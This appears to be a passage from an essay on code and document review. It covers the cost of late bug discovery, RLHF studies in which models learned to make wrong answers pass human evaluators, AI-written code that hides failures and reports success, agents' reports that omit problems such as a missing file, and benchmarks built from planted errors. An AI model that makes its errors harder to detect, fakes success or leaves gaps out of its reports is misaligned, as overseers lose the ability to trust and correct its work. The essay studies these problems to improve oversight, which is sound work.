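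Without planted errors or some other record of the true defects, even a lot of data may show little about how well a reviewer works. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied an AI reviewer that checked specifications, plans and other documents for AI coding projects. In 111 reports, it listed 508 problems, including 75 serious enough to block the work. Abdo and Brom write that they cannot tell how many of the 508 were real defects or how many others the reviewer missed.

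In 30 cases, the reviewer checked a document again after reporting no blocking problems, and in 6 of these it then reported one. These repeat reviews don't show whether the reviewer missed the problem the first time, because people or AI agents had changed the documents in between and could have introduced it. If the documents had stayed the same, a real problem in the second report would have been one that the first review missed.

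Kwon also points out that a review can look better than it is when a tool discards its doubtful comments before anyone sees them. The remaining comments may be more accurate, but the accuracy figure does not include any real errors the tool threw away. Someone has to check a sample of the discarded comments to see whether they included real errors.

### Whether late discovery costs more

Many software developers believe that an error costs far more to fix the later they find it. If so, an error that goes undetected for a long time would be expensive even if the review had been good. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every citation for this belief to one 1981 book based on projects from the 1970s. The book's chart shows costs rising about a hundredfold on large projects, even before delivery.

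Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers logged their working time and more than 47,000 defects. The table gives the median minutes to find, fix and check an error, according to where it arose and when the team dealt with it.

| Error arose in | First review | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
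| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

None of these increases was statistically significant, and none came close to a hundredfold. The only significant increase was for errors from the planning stage, which took 8 minutes in an early review and 24 in unit testing.

The results do not show that delay never matters. For requirements errors, the slowest tenth of fixes took at least 42 minutes in the first review and 126 in system testing, and a few slow fixes can affect a budget more than the median fix does. The projects were mostly small, and all used the same disciplined method, developed by the employer of two of the four researchers. But if fix times typically rose even tenfold before delivery, the increase should have been visible in these data.

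Comparing early and late fixes has a further problem, because teams find different errors early and late. Suppose an easy error always takes 10 minutes to fix and a hard one always takes 60, regardless of when someone finds it. In the 100-error document, the 74 errors caught in review take an average of 11 minutes each, and the 26 that escape take 45. The late fixes take about four times as long, although delay has not added time to any of them. The old studies may have overstated the effect of delay in this way. The newer data have no large rise, which suggests that the errors that survived longest in those projects did not take much more work to repair.

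The data from the 171 projects stop before delivery, so they cannot show what errors cost once people are using the software. Menzies and colleagues mention a workshop where participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that fixing a defect after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much as fixing it early in a large project. Nobody can check these figures, because the participants did not provide the data behind them.

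Repair is also only part of the cost of an error after delivery. If an error overcharges fifty customers a month, every month of delay adds fifty more refunds. The binary search bug, however, did users no harm for years. To estimate the harm from late discovery, a team needs to know when the error started to cause damage, but a version history records only when somebody introduced the error and fixed it.

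Even the team that fixes a security bug may not know when the damage began. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a phase in which at least one person knows about a vulnerability but the public does not. If that person is an attacker, they may have been exploiting the bug for years while the developers thought it was dormant.

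## What changes when AI systems produce and review the work

When an AI model produces the work, review can remove errors from that work and, if developers train the model on what reviewers approved, also change which errors it makes next. Programmers learn from review too, as Beizer pointed out, but a model can learn from far more judgements than any programmer receives.

### Filtering and learning

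In the 100-error document, 8 easy errors and 18 hard ones remain after one review, so 31% of the remaining errors are easy and 69% are hard. Suppose a model learns from documents like this one, and its next document also contains 100 errors, but in these new proportions, with 31 easy and 69 hard. The same reviewer, with the same skill, now misses about 65 errors instead of 26.

Holding the total at 100 is a pessimistic assumption, because a model that copied the reviewed document exactly would reproduce only the 26 errors still in it. The table compares several possibilities for the next document.

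| Next document | Easy errors | Hard errors | All escapes | Hard escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 80 | 20 | 26 | 18 |
| 100 errors in the mix that passed | 31 | 69 | 65 | 62 |
| 40 errors in the mix that passed | 12 | 28 | 26 | 25 |
| The 26 errors that passed | 8 | 18 | 17 | 16 |
| No easy errors, hard ones unchanged | 0 | 20 | 18 | 18 |

If the errors have the same mix of easy and hard to detect as those that passed review, fewer errors get past review when training cuts the total below about 40. The number of hard-to-detect errors that get past falls only when training cuts the total below about 29. Between those two totals, fewer errors get past review than before, but more hard-to-detect ones do.

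The effect of training depends on whether the model learns to avoid easy-to-detect errors or to replace them with ones the reviewer finds hard to detect. If about 9 of the 80 easy errors turn into hard ones, as many errors escape review as before, even if the model avoids the other 71.

The reviewer's catch rate does not reliably show which of these has happened. It is 35% in the second row of the table, where 65 errors escape, but only 10% in the last row, where 18 escape.

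### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a sample of a model's answers, and the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. This method rewards correct answers only as far as the judges can recognise them.

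In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how such training affects errors. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. They then paid people to judge work from before and after training, allowing three minutes per story question and ten per program. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers, counting only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

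| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved, but their wrong answers became harder to recognise. The comparison uses the same problems, so the rise cannot come from a change in which problems the model got wrong.

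In a pilot study, evaluators usually checked each program with two or three simple tests. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, out of 34 on average. After training, wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. Wrong programs from after training also contained fewer of the slips that evaluators looked for, such as reading past the end of a list. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy rose and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

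The story results now look much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that it cut each story off after about a page. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward a convincing argument but could not check it.

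Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer model and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49%, about the level of guessing, to 72%. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing. However, it did not fall as the reward rose, which it had done with the original code. They retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human evaluators.

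Wen's team replied in a version of the critique posted online, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that popular training software often shortens texts, and that real reviewers with little time cannot check a long article either. This fairly describes some reviews, but an experiment in which the model can rarely work out the right answer cannot show what it would learn if it could. When the model could work out the answer in the retest, training made it more accurate.

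The programming result has held up better, because nobody has retested it and its evaluators could run the code. The original software also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

A newer paper, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), found that training on a flawed reward barely changed a model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Sycophancy, measured as a false-positive rate, was 47.4% before training and 47.9% after ordinary training. With a method that also told the model how strict each evaluator was, the average rate fell to 21.6%, though the method worked in only six of nine runs.

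Together, these experiments suggest that training on approval can make errors harder to detect when reviewers cannot tell right from wrong, but can make a model more accurate when they can. Neither experiment measured how often each outcome occurs when commercial models are trained, and those models are far more capable than the ones Wen and colleagues used.

People can also miss errors in fluent AI writing when the system wasn't trained to win their approval. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators of AI answers had trouble spotting contradictions and subtle biases. They tended to skim, and when an answer was well structured, they filled in its gaps themselves.

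### Errors in AI-written code

Some programmers who use AI tools describe a characteristic error in which code keeps running after a failure and reports success. For example, a shop's program may try to save an order while the database is down, log the problem, and show the customer a confirmation anyway. Even when a test triggers such a failure, the tester may well miss it.

In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) suggests that training causes this, because the people who rate code penalise a crash more than a wrong result. Parris wrote a tool that scans code for such patterns and used it to compare 955 files attributed to AI with 955 human-written files of similar size in the same languages. It found 415 high-severity cases in the AI files and 231 in the human ones, a ratio of 1.8. The AI files had more in all three languages.

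Most of the individual checks show no such gap. The clearest difference was in exception handling, the code that deals with failures, where the tool counted 263 problems in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. The human files had more problems with background tasks, 96 against 80, and the counts for several other checks were nearly equal.

The findings are also patterns in code, not confirmed bugs, and programmers sometimes have good reasons to let a program continue after a failure. A few files can strongly affect the totals. In Parris's smaller pilot study, one file contained 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in human-written TypeScript.

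The data also do not show that training is the cause. Parris proposes, but has not yet run, a comparison of the same kind of model with and without human feedback. People also write empty error handlers, and in 2014 Yuan and colleagues traced catastrophic failures to them. The existing comparison of AI-written and human-written code is modest evidence that the AI-written code contained more of these patterns. Its AI files come from a collection that ends in August 2025, before the current models.

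In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) looked at errors that disappear before anyone submits the code. Anthropic's Claude models followed 678 instructions from a person to write all 21,000 lines of a program and a test suite of about the same size. Leith searched the session records for cases in which a test failed, Claude edited something, and the test then passed.

In 15 of the 105 cases where Claude generated code and a full record survived, Claude introduced an error and corrected it before saving the change to the project's history. Eight of these errors were in the tests and four were in the program. In the other three cases, Claude changed the program correctly but did not update the tests to match. The project's history contains none of these errors, so a study of recorded bugs would miss them.

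The 14% counts errors that Claude's own tests exposed, and less than a third of those were in the program. It doesn't measure how often Claude's finished code is wrong. Any misunderstanding that affected both the program and its tests would have left the tests passing, so the 14% would not include it. There is also no human figure to compare it with.

### AI-written changes that later failed

If AI models' errors were unusually likely to pass review, the models' accepted code changes should fail later more often than people's. Several studies from 2026 compare accepted changes by people with those by coding agents, which are AI systems that write and submit code with little supervision.

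*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 accepted changes for 90 days and counted how many were later reverted, or undone. Projects reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human changes, and changes by an agent called Devin about 1.3 times as often. The revert rates for the other three agents, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. In a much larger sample, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that projects reverted changes by Claude Code 32% less often than human changes.

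Tracing bugs back to their origin gives similar results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes by agents were slightly less likely than human changes to be traced as the source of a bug that was later fixed.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) shows how easily data on later bug fixes can mislead. At one company, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change than after their other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which does not repair errors. They were busier, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

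*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a contrary finding by Rahman and Shihab that developers modify agent-written code less often than human-written code. They also found that changes to agent-written code were more often corrections than adaptations to new needs, whereas changes to human-written code were more often adaptations.

These studies are good evidence that AI-written changes do not commonly pass review and then fail soon afterwards. They are much weaker evidence about subtle errors. Ninety days is a short time to wait, given that half of the bugs in Qu's Linux data took more than eight months to fix. An agent could have a low revert rate because it makes fewer errors or because its errors take longer to surface. Teams may also give agents easier tasks than they give people.

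### More code than people can review

AI tools can also change which errors survive by producing more work than people have time to check. Suppose a team's output doubles from one document to two, each with 100 errors, but its reviewer has time to read only one. The reviewed document keeps 26 errors and the unread one keeps all 100. Hard errors make up 30% of the 126 that escape, compared with 69% when the reviewer could read everything. Nearly five times as many errors escape, and a reader would easily have found most of them.

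How closely people check AI-written code is hard to establish. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined accepted changes by agents in public projects. The share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% in early 2026, about the same as for human changes. But 40% of agents' changes were examined only by the developer who had asked for them, compared with 22% of human changes. Whether agents' work appears to get more independent review than people's work, or less, depends on whether that developer counts as independent.

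AI tools now also do much of the reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that agents alone had reviewed 58% of the agent-written changes that had any recorded review, while people alone had reviewed 8%. Agents alone had also reviewed 53% of the human-written changes. These figures probably understate human review, since some people may have read the code without leaving a comment.

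### What AI reports leave out

When an agent finishes a long task, it usually writes a report on what it did, and a busy person may read the report instead of the work. That person can check a false statement if the report contains one, but has nothing to check when the report leaves something out.

Suppose someone asks an agent to total a company's sales from twelve monthly files, but the August file is missing. If the agent adds up the other eleven and reports the total without mentioning the missing file, the figure will look ordinary. A reader can find the error only by asking whether all twelve files were there.

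Training on human approval could make such omissions more common if the people judging the reports cannot see what is missing. Wen and colleagues did not test this.

Accuracy measures can miss omissions completely. Leith had two AI models check thousands of statements that Claude made to its user while writing the program, and confirmed a sample by hand. About 94% of simple factual statements were right, as were about 90% of explanations of how the code worked or why something had failed. Between a fifth and a quarter of responses contained at least one inaccuracy. These figures cover only what Claude said, so a response that left out a serious problem could still have scored 100%.

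Reviewers can make omissions easier to detect by asking for the missing information directly. If the agent has to list every file it expected and say whether it opened each one, it must either admit that the August file is missing or make a false statement that a reviewer can check.

### AI reviewers as filters

An AI reviewer also removes the errors it can find, so those that remain are harder to detect on average. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used this effect to build a difficult test. They had two models, GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write errors that would each undermine a main claim of a published machine learning paper. Each model first discarded the errors it judged too easy to detect. A fresh copy of the same model then searched the altered papers for the remaining errors, and the researchers discarded every one it found.

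| | GPT 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Errors written | 9,154 | 4,025 |
| Left after removing invalid, easy or badly inserted errors | 1,358 (15%) | 2,971 (74%) |
| Left after a fresh copy had searched for them | 632 (7%) | 1,560 (39%) |
| Share that the fresh copy found | 53% | 47% |
| Share of its own errors that the model found in the final test | 31% | 23% |

Each model's catch rate fell by about half between the search and the final test, much as the second reviewer's did in the 100-error example. Enrichment would explain this, but the conditions also changed. In the search, the models read the papers' source files and knew that somebody had broken a claim. In the final test, they read ordinary PDFs and could suggest up to ten passages, and the researchers counted errors as found under a more generous standard.

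In the final test, Xi and colleagues gave five models 713 papers with one planted error each. GPT 5 did best, finding 39.1% of the errors within ten suggestions and 9% with its first. These percentages are a poor guide to how many errors an AI reviewer would find in an ordinary paper, because the researchers had already removed most of the easy errors. The models also date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

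GPT 5's errors were harder for all five models to detect than Gemini's. GPT 5 may have written subtler errors or just discarded more of the easy ones. Xi and colleagues say their data cannot separate these explanations.

Filtering can also leave behind items that are not errors. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested whether models could tell a sound machine learning experiment from a version with a planted flaw. The three strongest models all failed on 290 of the 1,858 items. If their failures had been independent, they would all have failed on at most about 53. People with graduate training in the field then checked a sample. They agreed there was a real flaw in 93% of the items all three models got right, but in only 66% of those all three got wrong.

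If the sample is typical, about 14% of all the items had no valid flaw, compared with 34% of the items that every model failed. An error that seems hard to detect may therefore be a mistake in the answer key. Anyone who builds a test from errors that reviewers missed needs to check those errors again, because selecting them this way raises the share of invalid items.

An AI reviewer may also miss the kind of failure that Parris described. In a small comparison, Parris gave an AI model three files in which the scanner had reported problems on 22 checks. The model agreed on 5 of them, all in one file, and passed the other two files. The scanner's reports were not confirmed bugs, though, so the model may have been right to pass some of the code.

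### What AI review can add

The strongest argument for AI review is that it has already found serious errors that people and older tools had missed for years, as in Firefox and OpenBSD. Daniel Stenberg, who created the data transfer tool curl, says that skilled people using AI have found deep vulnerabilities that no earlier tool had found. But *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that he also received so many worthless AI-generated bug reports that he closed curl's bug bounty programme after six years.

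AI review is cheap enough to use on work that would otherwise get no review. In the example with two documents, even a poor AI reviewer that found only half of the easy errors and none of the hard ones would remove 40 errors from the unread document. This would cut the number of errors that escape the team from 126 to 86.

AI reviewers are also easier to study than people. A person who has found an error in a document will remember it, so a team can't measure how often that person would find it on a first reading. But the team can give an AI reviewer the same document many times and estimate how likely it is to detect each planted error. If the reviewer never finds a certain kind of error, the team knows to use another method for that kind.

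Better review can also improve training. Suppose an AI assistant helps the original reviewer find half of the hard errors instead of a tenth. After one pass, 8 easy errors and 10 hard ones remain. If a model then makes 100 errors in that mix, about 32 escape review, compared with 65 without the assistant. To bring escapes below the new starting point of 18, training must cut total errors below about 56, which is easier than meeting the earlier target of 40.

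This works only if the assistant does not share the original reviewer's blind spots.

To find out whether a model is learning to avoid errors or to make less visible ones, a team can keep one check out of the training. Suppose this separate check finds half of the errors that remain after the usual review. Out of 100 errors in the original mix of types, the usual reviewer finds 74 and the separate check finds 13 more. If the model later makes 100 errors in the same mix as those that passed review, the usual reviewer finds only 35. That could easily look like an improvement, but the number found by the separate check rises to 33.
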